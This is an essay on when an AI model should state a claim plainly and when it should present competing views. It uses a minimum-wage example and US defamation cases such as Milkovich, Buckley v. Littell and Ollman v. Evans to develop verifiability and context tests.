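# Fact or opinion: when an AI assistant should state a claim plainly and when it should present several views

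## The two kinds of statement and the choice an assistant faces

The everyday distinction between fact and opinion separates statements that evidence can show to be true or false from statements that express a judgement or a preference. Teachers and journalists rely on it, and the outcome of a defamation lawsuit can depend on it. It has also become a practical problem for AI assistants, conversational systems that use large language models to answer users' questions, because they have to decide, often several times in one reply, whether to state a claim plainly or set out competing views.

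### One question, four kinds of claim

Suppose a user in the United States asks, "Is a $15 minimum wage a good idea?" Senator Josh Hawley proposed a $15 federal floor in June 2025 (congress.wiki, *Higher Wages for American Workers Act of 2025*, 2025), and a Texas legislator filed a state bill for the same amount in November 2026 (Hooson, *Map compares US states' minimum wage as changes proposed*, 2026). Although the question is worded for a yes or a no, almost any useful answer will cover several claims that need different handling: what the minimum wage is now, what a rise would do to employment, whether the policy is fair, and quite possibly whether the present wage is "exploitative".

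The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour. This is a settled fact because evidence can answer the question, and has answered it well enough that informed people have no good reason for doubt. The official monthly series, FRED's *Federal Minimum Hourly Wage for Nonfarm Workers for the United States*, shows that figure through May 2026, and Hooson gives the same figure for November and dates the last change to 2009. But the right answer depends on which minimum the user is asking about. Utah, Kansas and Louisiana use the federal figure, while Washington's minimum is $17.13, so a federal floor of $15 would not raise the pay of a minimum-wage worker in Seattle. Federal law also lets employers pay tipped staff a cash wage of $2.13 if tips make up the difference. An assistant should therefore state the federal figure plainly, with its date and scope, rather than present it as one view among several.

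Whether raising the minimum wage to $15 would reduce employment is also a matter for evidence, but it is hard to settle because nobody can observe the same economy without the raise. Economists have to estimate what employment would have been, usually from places that did not raise their own minimum, and the result depends heavily on how they do it.

Studies of California's fast-food minimum wage have reached very different results. In April 2024 the state raised the minimum at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimate from each of two official data sets that after two years employment in the state's limited-service restaurants was about 3.5 percent lower than it would have been without the increase. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*,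 runs 32 versions of the analysis on the same data sets. His estimates of the own-wage elasticity (the percentage change in employment for each one percent that the policy adds to pay) run from −0.29 to +0.26. He puts the rise in pay at about 7 percent, so the estimates range from roughly a 2 percent fall in employment to a 2 percent gain. A standard comparison with other places gives −0.19, but the figure shrinks to −0.04 when Dube reweights the comparison group so that its earlier path matches California's. A working paper from the University of California, Berkeley, which Fortune (2026) reported in April, uses payroll records and phone-location data and finds no loss of employment.

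The wider literature narrows this somewhat. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) tabulates medians from a review of 72 published studies. The median elasticity is −0.13 overall, −0.40 for studies from before 2010 and −0.04 for those since. Estimates may well be converging on a small effect for modest rises, but $15 would more than double the wage in Texas, and results from small rises may not carry over to a large one. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares estimates for US lawmakers, examined a $15 federal minimum wage. The median estimate in CBO's *Effects on Employment and Family Income of Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage* is 1.3 million jobs lost, with about a two-thirds chance that the true number lies between roughly zero and 3.7 million.

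Economists' comments fit that range. Nearly 40 percent of a panel of leading economists were uncertain whether a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment, Chicago Booth reported in 2015. When the Kent Clark Center, which polls academic economists, asked a panel about a $15 federal minimum, several members called the evidence mixed. Pol Antràs of Harvard wrote that the evidence pointed to minimal effects, but that the size of the increase made it hard to tell. This is an open question because it is verifiable but the evidence is too weak or conflicting to decide it. An assistant can still say, for example, that very large job losses from modest rises look unlikely, but it cannot say flatly that a $15 minimum will or won't destroy jobs.

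Even if economists agreed that the number was exactly 1.3 million, people could still disagree about whether the policy was fair, because some would lose work so that others could earn more. One person may think that a decent wage for those in work justifies the loss, and another that no policy should price the least employable out of a job. More payroll data would not settle this, because they don't disagree about the data. They disagree about a value judgement, a statement about what is good, fair, beautiful or right, which evidence alone does not decide. A single comment can contain both kinds of claim. Christian Leuz, another respondent in the Kent Clark Center poll, wrote that $15 would probably lower employment for some places and groups, by an unclear amount, and that since it could also reduce poverty on net it "might be worthwhile". He makes a claim about effects until the last three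 words, where he weighs those effects against each other. The user's original question, whether $15 is a "good idea", also asks for a value judgement that depends partly on the answer to an open question.

"Exploitative" is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) opens by defining exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. This definition is partly descriptive, since someone has to take an advantage, and partly a moral verdict, since the advantage has to be unfair. Philosophers call such words thick concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of "courageous", which describes a person as willing to face risk and also praises them for it. Labels of this sort, such as "extremist" or "fraudulent", are characterisations, which mix factual content with evaluation.

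A dispute over such a claim can be mostly about its evaluative half. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Marx held that workers are exploited when they have no choice but to sell their labour for less than the full value of what they produce. By that standard, $15 an hour is exploitative too if the employer keeps part of the value. Locke thought the just price was the market rate, so a seller did wrong by charging the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sold for 100. If the same principle applies to wages, an employer who pays the local rate exploits nobody. A Marxist and a Lockean could therefore agree about every figure on a payslip and still disagree about whether the wage is exploitative. An assistant that refers in passing to "the exploitative federal minimum" takes a side in that disagreement, probably without the user noticing.

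A claim can be verifiable without having been verified, because it is enough that evidence could in principle show it to be true or false. The employment effect of a $15 federal minimum wage is verifiable in this sense, even though Congress has never enacted one. A claim can also be disputed without being an open question. For years some Americans disputed that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. Their doubts were real and widely publicised, but the evidence gave an informed person no good reason to share them. Some open questions are undisputed because nobody has studied them.

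### Two errors, and why a single rule cannot avoid both

An assistant can make two opposite mistakes. One is false balance, where it presents views as comparably supported when the evidence clearly favours one, as in "Some sources put the federal minimum wage at $7.25, though others disagree." The other is stating opinion as fact, where it treats a value judgement, or one side of an open question, as settled, as in "A $15 minimum wage is fair."

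Both errors also occur in journalism. In *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) sort biased sentences into 38 types, including "False Balance Bias" and "Opinionated Bias". They trace false balance to journalists' wish to be fair, which leads them to present both sides and let the audience judge. This works for opinions and interpretations, but not for matters where the truth does not lie somewhere in the middle. Menzner and Leidner add that accusations of bias, whether true or not, can push journalists to over-correct by including the other side's talking points even where these have no factual basis.

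A rule written to prevent only one of the two errors leads to the other. The rule "always give both sides" stops an assistant from announcing that a $15 minimum wage is fair, but it also makes the assistant invent a dispute over whether the current minimum is $7.25. The rule "always give a direct answer" removes that imaginary dispute, but the assistant will then say that $15 is fair, or that it kills jobs, in the same tone it uses for the current figure. Each rule prescribes one manner of speaking for every kind of claim, so under either rule, a user who asks one ordinary question about the minimum wage will get a distorted answer.

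A rule based on how answers affect the audience fails in a similar way. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, considers training an AI system never to shift anyone's political views. But people sometimes ought to change their minds because better facts or arguments have turned up. A system trained this way would have to avoid good arguments, and it might hide crucial information or lie to keep users' views unchanged. Stray instead proposes "maximum equal approval". On a controversial topic, the system should choose an answer that equal shares of each side would say fairly includes their perspective, and those shares should be as large as possible. This seems a reasonable target for questions about whether a minimum wage is fair. But it would reward humouring people who doubt that Obama was born in the United States, unless someone had already ruled that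 the question was not controversial in the relevant sense. So the proposal leaves the hard part, deciding which claims count as controversial, to be done beforehand.

### What defamation law offers

Courts have long sorted fact from opinion, mostly in defamation cases. Defamation is a legal claim for injury to reputation through a false statement of fact. The Digital Media Law Project's *Defamation* page explains that the term covers both libel, which is written or otherwise fixed, and slander, which is spoken, and that a true statement creates no liability for defamation, however hurtful it is. Open Casebook's *Defamation* quotes the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which the statement must tend to lower a person "in the estimation of the community" or discourage others from dealing with them.

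A defamation claim depends on a false statement, so judges have to ask which statements can be false. "He took the money" can be, but "He is a dreadful man" perhaps cannot, and if people could sue over remarks like that, few would risk criticising anyone powerful. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co*, lawyers long presumed that opinion was protected, partly because American common law developed in reaction to the persecution of people in England who criticised royalty. In the 1990 case itself, a high-school wrestling coach sued over a newspaper article that implied he had committed perjury. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to create blanket protection for opinion. It described its decision as a balance between free discussion of public issues and society's interest in preventing and redressing attacks on reputation.

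That balance makes the case law a natural place to look for guidance. If a judge treats a factual accusation as opinion, an injured person is left without a remedy, while the opposite mistake punishes someone for holding a view. Judges therefore had to develop tests that guard against both mistakes and apply them to particular sentences in particular settings, as an assistant must. The comparison is far from complete, because a court asks early on whether a statement could be proved false and leaves the proving to a trial. An assistant has no trial to wait for, so it also needs a way to tell whether there is already enough evidence to answer the question.

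### Are fact and opinion opposites at all?

Philosophers have raised a more basic objection, that "fact" and "opinion" don't name opposites. A fact is a state of affairs in the world, while an opinion is someone's state of mind about the world. John Corvino starts from this contrast in "The Fact/Opinion Distinction", his 2015 essay in The Philosophers' Magazine. He borrows a test for it from Perry Weddle, who points out that it makes sense to ask "Whose opinion is it?" but never "Whose fact is it?" If that is right, a person's opinion can match a fact, and asking whether something is "fact or opinion" poses a false choice.

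Corvino goes further, because this contrast doesn't explain how people sort beliefs and statements themselves into "factual" ones and "opinions". People readily call "There is beer in my refrigerator" factual and "Genocide is wrong" an opinion, but struggle to state the rule they are following. The rule can't be that factual statements are true, since there may be no beer. It can't be whether the subject matter depends on anyone's mind, since people usually call "God created the earth" an opinion, although whether God did so doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Nor can it be the difference between describing and evaluating, since people also count election forecasts as opinions, and forecasts don't evaluate anything. Corvino concludes that the popular distinction conflates several others. He proposes instead that a statement of fact has objective content and good evidence behind it, while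 a statement of opinion either has subjective content or lacks good evidence. Ultimately, he would rather drop the distinction and ask people for their reasons.

His tidier version is an improvement, but it groups together questions that an assistant should treat differently. It puts the employment effect of a $15 wage in the same category as the wage's fairness, the first because good evidence is lacking and the second (if fairness is subjective) because of its content. An assistant should report estimates of the employment effect and say how uncertain they are, but for fairness it has only considerations that people weigh differently. The legal vocabulary adds to the confusion, because a "statement of fact" in a defamation case can be false, and must be for the claim to succeed, whereas in ordinary speech a false fact is a contradiction.

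Asking two questions about each claim is more useful than classifying it as fact or opinion. The first is whether evidence can show the claim to be true or false. If it can, the second is whether the evidence now available leaves an informed person any good reason for doubt. A claim is settled if it is verifiable and no such reason remains, open if the evidence cannot yet decide it, and a value judgement if evidence alone could never decide it. An assistant has to split a characterisation into its factual and evaluative parts before either question makes sense.

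This scheme leaves open whether moral claims are objective, which philosophers still debate. It also doesn't justify replying "That's just your opinion," the retort Corvino most dislikes. "Genocide is wrong" is a value judgement under this scheme, but an assistant that responded by laying out the case for genocide would have misunderstood the label's purpose.

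## The verifiability test: can the statement be proved false?

Whether evidence could prove a claim false is also one of the main questions American courts now ask about a supposed opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this test in 1990, in the wrestling coach's case, after lower courts had protected "opinion" for sixteen years based on a passing remark.

### From "no false idea" to "provable as false"

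The remark comes from *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). A Chicago policeman had shot and killed a youth, and the family hired a lawyer named Elmer Gertz to sue him. A monthly magazine that promoted the views of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, then ran an article accusing Gertz of helping to frame the policeman as part of a Communist campaign against the police. The writer called Gertz a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter" and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. Gertz sued for libel. In the Supreme Court, the dispute was about fault. Public officials suing for libel already had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew its statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The magazine's publisher wanted the same protection against Gertz, a private citizen, and the Court refused.

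Before reaching that ruling, Justice Lewis Powell stated a premise that he thought nobody disputed. "Under the First Amendment there is no such thing as a false idea," he wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court. He said that competing ideas, rather than judges and juries, should correct a harmful opinion, but that false statements of fact have no constitutional value. He did not explain how to tell an idea from a statement of fact, because the Court did not need that distinction to decide the case.

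Lower courts nevertheless took the passage to mean that opinions were immune from defamation claims. Eversole (1998) reports in *Eight Years After Milkovich* that by 1990 every federal appeals circuit and the courts of at least 36 states had read it that way. Appeals judge Henry Friendly complained that lawyers opened every such argument with the passage even though *Gertz* "did not remotely concern the question".

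A case about the burden of proof gave the test a better foundation. In 1975 and 1976, the Philadelphia Inquirer published five articles suggesting that a chain of beer and snack stores had links to organised crime and used them to influence the state government. Maurice Hepps, the main shareholder of the company that franchised the stores, sued. Pennsylvania courts traditionally presumed that a defamatory statement was false, so the newspaper had to prove it true. In *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that when a newspaper reports on a matter of public concern, the person suing must prove the statement false.

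Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that some trials will never establish whether a statement is true, so whichever side carries the burden of proof will lose some cases it deserved to win. If newspapers carried it, they might keep quiet about true things they could not prove in court. O'Connor preferred to put the burden on the person suing, and accepted that this would protect some speech that is "false, but unprovably so".

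*Hepps* was about an accusation that everyone treated as a factual claim, but its rule also affects opinions. Someone who has to prove a statement false cannot win if no evidence could disprove it, as the Court concluded four years later.

### The coach and the "big lie"

In February 1974 a high-school wrestling meet in Maple Heights, Ohio, turned into a brawl with the visiting team from Mentor, and several people were hurt. The Maple Heights coach, Michael Milkovich, and the school superintendent, H. Don Scott, testified at a hearing held by the state's high-school athletic association. The association put the Maple Heights team on probation for a year, barred it from the next state tournament and censured Milkovich. Some parents and wrestlers sued, arguing that the association had not followed fair procedures. Milkovich and Scott testified again, and the judge overturned the punishment.

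The next day a local newspaper ran a column by Theodore Diadiun under the headline "Maple beat the law with the 'big lie'". Diadiun had been at both the meet and the association's hearing, and he wrote that the story the two men told the association was nothing like what he had seen. He had not been in court, so he relied on an association official, who said that some of what the judge heard "sounded pretty darned unfamiliar". Diadiun still wrote that the lesson for students was "If you get in a jam, lie your way out," and that anyone who had attended the meet "knows in his heart" that Milkovich and Scott had lied under oath.

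Milkovich sued, and the litigation lasted nearly fifteen years. Ohio's supreme court held in 1984 that the column made factual accusations. In 1986, in Scott's separate suit over the same column, it held that the column was protected opinion. The judges still thought the accusation was specific and verifiable, but they gave more weight to signals such as the heading "TD Says" and the column's place on the sports page. They used a list of factors from *Ollman v. Evans* (1984), a case about how readers understand a statement in context. An Ohio appeals court then applied the second ruling to Milkovich, who took his case to the U.S. Supreme Court.

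In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal*, the Court ruled for Milkovich by seven votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the remark in *Gertz* only restated an old argument for free trade in ideas and was never meant to exempt "anything that might be labeled 'opinion'". He saw no need for a separate privilege for opinion, because existing rules already protected it. The main rule, which he drew from *Hepps*, is that a statement on a matter of public concern "must be provable as false" before anyone can be liable for it, at least when the defendant is a media organization. Another rule protects statements that nobody could reasonably take as fact, such as obvious exaggeration.

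Rehnquist's best-known example is "In my opinion John Jones is a liar." The speaker implies that he knows facts showing that Jones told an untruth. Adding "in my opinion" doesn't remove that implication, and the sentence can harm Jones as much as "Jones is a liar" would. If those words were enough to avoid liability, anyone could safely make any accusation by putting "I think" in front of it. Rehnquist contrasts this with the opinion that Mayor Jones shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin. That remark is about as insulting, but it wouldn't support a lawsuit because no evidence could prove the charge of ignorance false.

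An assistant still presents the user with a factual accusation when it hedges with "Some would say the senator took bribes" or "It could be argued that the senator took bribes." The hedge doesn't turn the accusation into a matter of perspective or give the user any evidence for it.

The Court held that a reasonable reader could find an accusation of perjury in Diadiun's column, and that someone could test the accusation by comparing what Milkovich told the athletic association with what he later told the judge. The Ohio court had made a similar point in Scott's case, where it mentioned transcripts and the witnesses who had been present.

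This comparison might not have settled the matter. If the two accounts differed, Milkovich might have lied to the association and told the truth in court, or the two hearings might have covered different subjects, as Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent. Perjury also requires a deliberate falsehood, so an honest mistake would not count. But the majority needed only to find that evidence bore on the question. It sent the case back to Ohio without deciding whether Milkovich had lied.

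Brennan agreed with the majority's rule almost entirely but disagreed about what Diadiun had asserted. He thought readers could tell from the column's "apparently" and "probably" that Diadiun was guessing about what happened in court. The justices therefore applied nearly the same test but reached opposite results because they read the column as making different claims.

### The steps, and four easy and less easy cases

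No single opinion sets the test out as a procedure, but the cases imply one:

1. Fix the meaning of the statement.
2. Ask what evidence would show that statement to be false.
3. Ask whether such evidence could exist.

Brennan uses an example to show why we have to settle what a statement means before testing whether it is false. Riley tells his friends that Smith cheats at cards, and Smith responds by proving that he did not rob a convenience store, which does not disprove Riley's claim. An assistant makes the same mistake when it "corrects" a claim that the user did not make.

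Dates are among the easiest claims to test, but even a date can be ambiguous until we settle what it refers to. "The *Milkovich* case dates from 1990" is true if it refers to the Supreme Court's decision, which the official reports date to 21 June 1990, but false if it refers to the lawsuit, which began in the 1970s. Once the meaning is fixed, existing court records can show whether the claim is false. An assistant should give the date and say which event it refers to.

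A claim about someone's motive is verifiable, even though nobody can observe a motive directly and the evidence often falls short. Suppose someone says that a mayor closed a library to punish its director. This could mean that punishment was the only reason or that it was one of several. Either version would look doubtful if the closure had been in the budget before the two quarrelled, or if the mayor had closed every library of that size. Courts regularly weigh this kind of evidence, and the actual malice rule itself depends on what a publisher knew or doubted, which is a fact about someone's mind. Rehnquist notes that even "I think Jones lied" can be false in two ways, since Jones may have told the truth and the speaker may not think that he lied. If a user asks why the mayor closed the library, an assistant should report the evidence about the decision and how much it establishes, rather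 than offer a "supporters' perspective" and a "critics' perspective", which would suggest that the mayor's reasons depend on whom one asks.

"The mayor will lose the next election" is a prediction that no evidence can disprove until election night. It still passes the test, unlike a value judgement, because the result could prove it false. Until then the claim remains open, and an assistant can give a probability and explain what it rests on. "The town will come to regret this mayor" can't be checked until someone specifies a date and a measure of regret.

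Whether a ranking can be proved false depends on whether the speaker has named a measure. An appeals court described William F. Buckley Jr.'s newspaper column as the third most widely sold column of political commentary in 1968 and 1969. Sales records could refute that. The same court called him "perhaps the leading advocate" of conservative ideas, without saying whether it meant the most read, the most persuasive or the most admired by other conservatives. Some of those meanings can be checked, while others involve a value judgement. An assistant asked for "the best" of anything can often answer plainly once it has named a measure, provided it doesn't present that measure as the only possible one.

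### "Fascist": one paragraph, two kinds of charge

The court was describing Buckley because he had sued over a political label. In 1969 Franklin Littell, a Methodist minister and church historian, published *Wild Tongues*, a book about political extremism for general readers. It described the "fellow traveler" as someone who stays at the edge of a totalitarian movement and serves its purposes without submitting to its discipline. Littell named Buckley, the editor of the conservative magazine National Review, as the outstanding American example. Buckley took this to mean that Littell was calling him a fellow traveler of fascism.

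In *Buckley v. Littell* (1975), the trial judge in the Southern District of New York read it the same way and found it libellous. He understood Littell to be accusing Buckley of sympathising with conspiracy and subversion, which he considered a matter of fact. He awarded Buckley one dollar in compensation and $7,500 in punitive damages.

In *Buckley v. Littell* (1976), the Second Circuit reversed the trial judge on this point. The judges concluded that the content of Littell's labels was so "debatable, loose and varying" that nobody could prove them true or false. At times Littell seemed to treat "fascist" and "radical right" as the same thing, and his "fellow traveler" could be a conscious supporter or an innocent dupe. Buckley himself had once applied the word "fascist" to another writer's views on university education, and he testified that whether he would call a certain magazine openly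 fascist depended partly on whom he was talking to. The judges contrasted these labels with an accusation that someone belongs to the Communist Party, which membership evidence could confirm or refute.

But Buckley won on another sentence from the same passage. Littell had compared him to Westbrook Pegler, a columnist who "lied day after day" about Quentin Reynolds and lost a libel suit over it, and had added that several people could take Buckley to court too. The Second Circuit held that this was a factual charge of libellous journalism, which evidence could test. The evidence went against Littell. He could not recall any specific lies and said he meant lies on "a theoretical level". Only one earlier libel suit against Buckley had succeeded, and it had ended in a settlement. The court upheld the award for this sentence alone and cut the punitive damages to $1,000.

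An assistant summarising Littell's passage would therefore need to treat neighbouring sentences differently. It could report "fellow traveler" as Littell's characterisation, explain what he seems to have meant and say that Buckley rejected the label. But it should not present the charge of habitual libel as one side of a debate about Buckley's politics, because that charge was false.

### Where the test gives way

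The two *Buckley* decisions show how much the result depends on the first step. The trial judge gave the label a definite meaning and treated it as fact, while the appeals judges thought any definite meaning would be arbitrary and treated it as opinion. The Supreme Court had been less cautious in *Gertz*, where Powell listed "Leninist" and "Communist-fronter" among the article's "serious inaccuracies" and wrote that there was no basis for either. This is hard to reconcile with the view that political labels are too loose to be false. The cases may differ because nothing in Gertz's life fitted those labels on any ordinary reading, whereas Buckley's politics were at least on the side of the spectrum Littell was describing. A vague word can still have clear cases. "Tall" has no exact boundary, but it is false of a five-foot man. So the vagueness of "fascist" is no reason for an assistant to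 offer two perspectives on whether a mainstream social democrat is one.

A vague claim that sounds like an opinion can sometimes be tested by splitting it into specific claims. The television commentator Andy Rooney said of Rain-X, a treatment for car windscreens, that "it didn't work". Eversole recounts that a federal appeals court found this statement verifiable because one could test whether the product repels rain, makes windows easier to clean and improves visibility.

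A different problem arises when evidence could have existed but does not. Dissenting in *Hepps*, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that an honest person might be unable to disprove malicious gossip because records are missing, memories have faded, or nobody else saw what happened. The accusation may also depend on the actions of a third person the victim barely knows. He thought this had happened to Hepps, since the most specific charge against the stores rested on their dealings with an alleged crime figure. Stevens feared that the majority had given "character assassins" a licence to say anything that could be neither verified nor disproved.

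The phrase "provable as false" hides this problem because it covers two questions, which Eversole separates. One is whether evidence can refute a statement of that type, and the other is whether the plaintiff's evidence does refute it. Suppose a fire had destroyed every transcript of Milkovich's testimony and all the witnesses had died. "He lied under oath" would still be a claim about something that did or did not happen, though nobody could find out which. In court, Milkovich would lose much as a man suing over the word "dreadful" would. An assistant can explain why people disagree about whether a man's character is dreadful, but when asked about the lost testimony, it should say that no evidence survives and should not repeat the accusation as if it were one respectable view among others.

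Characterisations cause the most trouble because only part of what they say can be proved false. "Liar" implies at least one deliberate untruth, which evidence can refute, but it also condemns the person, perhaps for a settled habit of lying. Even Rehnquist's safe example includes a factual claim. Evidence can show whether Mayor Jones accepts the teachings of Marx and Lenin, though it may not be able to show whether accepting them is ignorant. If he had spent his career attacking Marxism, the remark would mislead people about him, and someone who asked an assistant about it would want to know that first.

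"Scam" can mean poor value for money or deliberate deception, and courts reached different conclusions about it in two cases that Eversole discusses. In Colorado, a television station called a product a scam and said that its buyers "were being taken". The state's supreme court treated this as the station's opinion of the product's worth, partly because viewers had heard the facts behind it. In Illinois, two radio presenters told a man promoting a cartoon festival for charity that he was "scamming" them and that there was no such festival. The Illinois court held that their statements were factual enough to be proved true or false. The two rulings can be reconciled, since the Illinois presenters had added a plain claim about whether an event existed. If an assistant uses the word without saying which meaning it intends, many readers will assume deception.

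### What lower courts did after 1990

In a student article for the Indiana Law Review, Eversole found that the Supreme Court's decision had not made the law more uniform by 1998, which suggests that verifiability alone does not settle these cases. Most of the courts he discusses still weighed a statement's wording and setting much as they had before, as Brennan's dissent had said they could. A smaller number asked only whether the statement, taken literally, could be proved true or false. He cites an earlier survey by Kathryn Dix Sowle, who counted eight different ways of applying the decision within its first four years. Eversole compares cases without sampling them, so his claim about the "vast majority" of courts is an impression rather than a measured share, but the cases themselves show that courts disagreed.

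A reviewer in the New York Times accused the author Dan Moldea of "sloppy journalism". A federal appeals court first held that the accusation was factual enough to be proved true or false, and that Moldea could sue. The court changed its position on rehearing, and the judge who had written the first decision admitted that he had been wrong to ignore that the words came from a book review.

Several states also went back to protecting opinion as such, this time under their own constitutions, as the Supreme Court's ruling allowed. They included Ohio, where Milkovich's case began. New York's highest court applied both approaches to one letter in a science journal, which criticised a company's use of chimpanzees in research. Under the federal test, the court found the letter's statements factual enough to prove true or false, but the company lost because it had not proved them false. The court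 then held that under the state constitution the average reader would take the letter as opinion.

This history shows why designers of an assistant should not copy results from court decisions. A court may call a statement "opinion" because no evidence could refute it, or because readers of that kind of publication would not take it literally. Only the first reason concerns whether the claim can be checked.

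### The objection that the law has a different purpose

A more general reason to be wary of borrowing from defamation law is that courts use it to decide whether someone must pay, and they deliberately favour the speaker. Powell wrote in *Gertz* that the law's purpose is to compensate people for the harm that defamatory falsehoods do to them, but that the Constitution requires "that we protect some falsehood in order to protect speech that matters". For this reason, *Hepps* resolves doubt in the speaker's favour, and a newspaper that makes an honest mistake about a senator will usually owe nothing even after the senator has proved the mistake.

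An assistant that adopted this tilt could repeat any accusation that nobody could disprove, but it should have evidence before repeating one at all. The legal rule is tolerable partly because people can answer back. Powell calls contradicting the lie the first remedy of anyone who has been defamed, and public figures usually have ways to do it. Someone an assistant describes wrongly in a private conversation will probably never find out, and so will have no chance to reply.

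Courts also don't order speakers to be balanced. Littell was free to call Buckley a fellow traveller without giving Buckley's side, and Buckley was free to be just as unfair to Littell in his column. When judges hold that a statement is protected as opinion, they mean that the speaker is not liable for it, not that it is reasonable or deserves a place beside other perspectives in an assistant's answer. An assistant that treated every protected statement as one side of a legitimate debate would produce a great deal of false balance.

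This objection seems right as far as it goes. It rules out using the outcome of a lawsuit as a guide to how an assistant should present a claim. But courts routinely separate the question of what would prove a statement false from the legal consequences. The Supreme Court held that the charge against Milkovich was verifiable, but it did not decide whether the charge was false or whether anyone was to blame for printing it. The judges in the Rain-X case found Rooney's remark factual, but he still won because the manufacturer failed to prove that the product worked. Neither the burden of proof nor the wish to protect speech affected whether either claim was checkable.

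An assistant can decide how to treat a claim by asking what would prove it false. Suppose a newspaper says that a mayor is mean-spirited, that forty years ago he took a bribe from a man who has since died and left no records, and that a court convicted him of theft. The reporter got the conviction wrong by confusing him, in good faith, with someone of the same name. The mayor would probably lose a lawsuit over any of these statements, so the legal result doesn't show how an assistant should treat each one. Nothing could prove that he isn't mean-spirited, so an assistant can describe how he has behaved and let the user judge. Evidence about the bribe may once have existed, so the assistant should say that the allegation is unproven and that there may be no way left to check it. The court file would show that the thief was another man, and the assistant should say so without offering a second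 view.

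## The context test: how would a reasonable reader take it?

We have to know what a statement claims before we can ask what would prove it false, and the words alone often leave that unclear. A theatre critic who writes that the lead actor "murdered Hamlet" means that the performance was bad. American courts ask how a reasonable reader would take the words in their setting. The best-known attempt to turn that question into a method is *Ollman v. Evans* (1984), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges built on two Supreme Court cases about insults that sounded like accusations of crime.

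### "Blackmail" and "traitor"

*Greenbelt Cooperative Publishing Association v. Bresler* (1970) concerned a developer who wanted the city of Greenbelt, Maryland, to relax its zoning rules so that he could build high-density housing. The city was also trying to buy another piece of his land for a school, so he could vary the price depending on what it did about his housing. At public meetings people called this "blackmail", and a local newspaper reported the remark. Bresler sued, arguing that the paper had accused him of a crime, and won, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. The newspaper had described his offers accurately and fully, so readers could see that they were legal and that his critics thought them unreasonable. The Court wrote that even "the most careless reader" must have recognised "blackmail" as "rhetorical hyperbole".

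The Court decided *Letter Carriers v. Austin* in 1974, on the same day as *Gertz*. A postal workers' union had printed a "List of Scabs" in its newsletter, naming employees who had not joined. The list appeared below a definition, usually attributed to Jack London, that called the scab a traitor to God, country, family and class. Three of the employees sued and won, but the Supreme Court again reversed. Nobody reading a union newsletter would have thought that these three had committed the crime of treason. The Court based its decision on federal labour law, but it reasoned about readers just as it had in *Bresler*.

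In both cases the setting changed the claim into a value judgement. "Blackmail" meant something like "an unfair use of bargaining power", and "traitor" meant "someone who let the rest of us down".

An assistant can accidentally remove this context when it summarises. Suppose a user pastes in the minutes of the Greenbelt meetings and asks what the residents accused Bresler of. "They accused him of blackmail" repeats the residents' word but gives a false impression, because it omits the offers that made the word harmless. A better answer would be that they called his bargaining "blackmail", meaning that he was using the school site to get his zoning changes.

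### The professor with "no status"

In March 1978 a search committee at the University of Maryland nominated Bertell Ollman, a Marxist political scientist at New York University, to head its department of government and politics. Some politicians objected because he was a Marxist. On 4 May the Washington Post ran a column by Rowland Evans and Robert Novak titled "The Marxist Professor's Intentions". Evans and Novak presented themselves as neutral. They wrote that the politicians were wrong to oppose Ollman for his beliefs, but that nobody was asking whether he intended to use the classroom for indoctrination.

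They quoted an article in which Ollman claimed that most of his students finished his course with a "Marxist outlook". They reported that he had run twice for the council of the American Political Science Association and come last of 16 candidates each time. Near the end they quoted an unnamed political scientist, whose scholarship and liberal reputation they called well known, as saying that "Ollman has no status within the profession, but is a pure and simple ..." Asked whether he would say so publicly, he said there was "no chance of it".

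The Post printed a reply from Ollman four days later, and the university's president eventually refused to appoint him. Ollman sued the columnists for $1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. A trial judge ruled for the columnists, but an appeals panel held that Ollman could sue over the "no status" remark. Eleven judges of the D.C. Circuit then reheard the case.

Judge Kenneth Starr, who wrote the court's opinion, proposed four questions for deciding whether the average reader would take a statement as fact:

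1. Do the words have a precise meaning that people generally share?
2. Can anyone verify the statement?
3. How does the rest of the article or column affect it?
4. What kind of writing is it, and what do readers expect from writing of that kind?

On shared meaning, Starr cited a New York case in which the court let a judge sue over the word "corrupt", which implies bribery or something close to it, but not over "incompetent", which was too vague. He also asked whether a claim could be verified, partly because a sensible reader won't think a claim conveys specific facts if there is no plausible way to check it. Jurors who had to rule on such a claim might simply punish a view they disliked.

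Starr's example for the surrounding text came from a Boston magazine, which had written that a television sports reporter was taking a course in remedial speaking. A Massachusetts court decided that readers would take this as a joke about how the man talked, even though the claim sounds easy to check. It appeared in a list of one-line jokes about the city's best and worst sports personalities, with cartoons, near a comparison between hockey players and a gargoyle. On the kind of writing, Starr pointed out that being called corrupt by a soapbox orator is quite different from being called corrupt in a research monograph on corruption.

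Starr gave no formula for weighing the answers against each other, but most of Ollman's complaints could be settled without one. To decide whether Ollman was an "outspoken proponent of political Marxism", a jury would have had to separate political Marxism from the non-political kind, "whatever that may be". The remarks about his article came with accurate quotations, and readers know that a critic is offering an interpretation.

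Starr called "no status" "the most troublesome statement in the column", but still found it to be opinion. It appeared on a page that newspapers reserve for comment, in a column that mostly raised questions. Evans and Novak had already told readers that Ollman taught at a respected university and that a committee had chosen him to run a department elsewhere, so "no status" could only be an exaggeration. The source had also refused to make the remark publicly. Starr accepted that the same quotation in a news report, or in an academic study that rated scholars' standing, would be "quite another matter".

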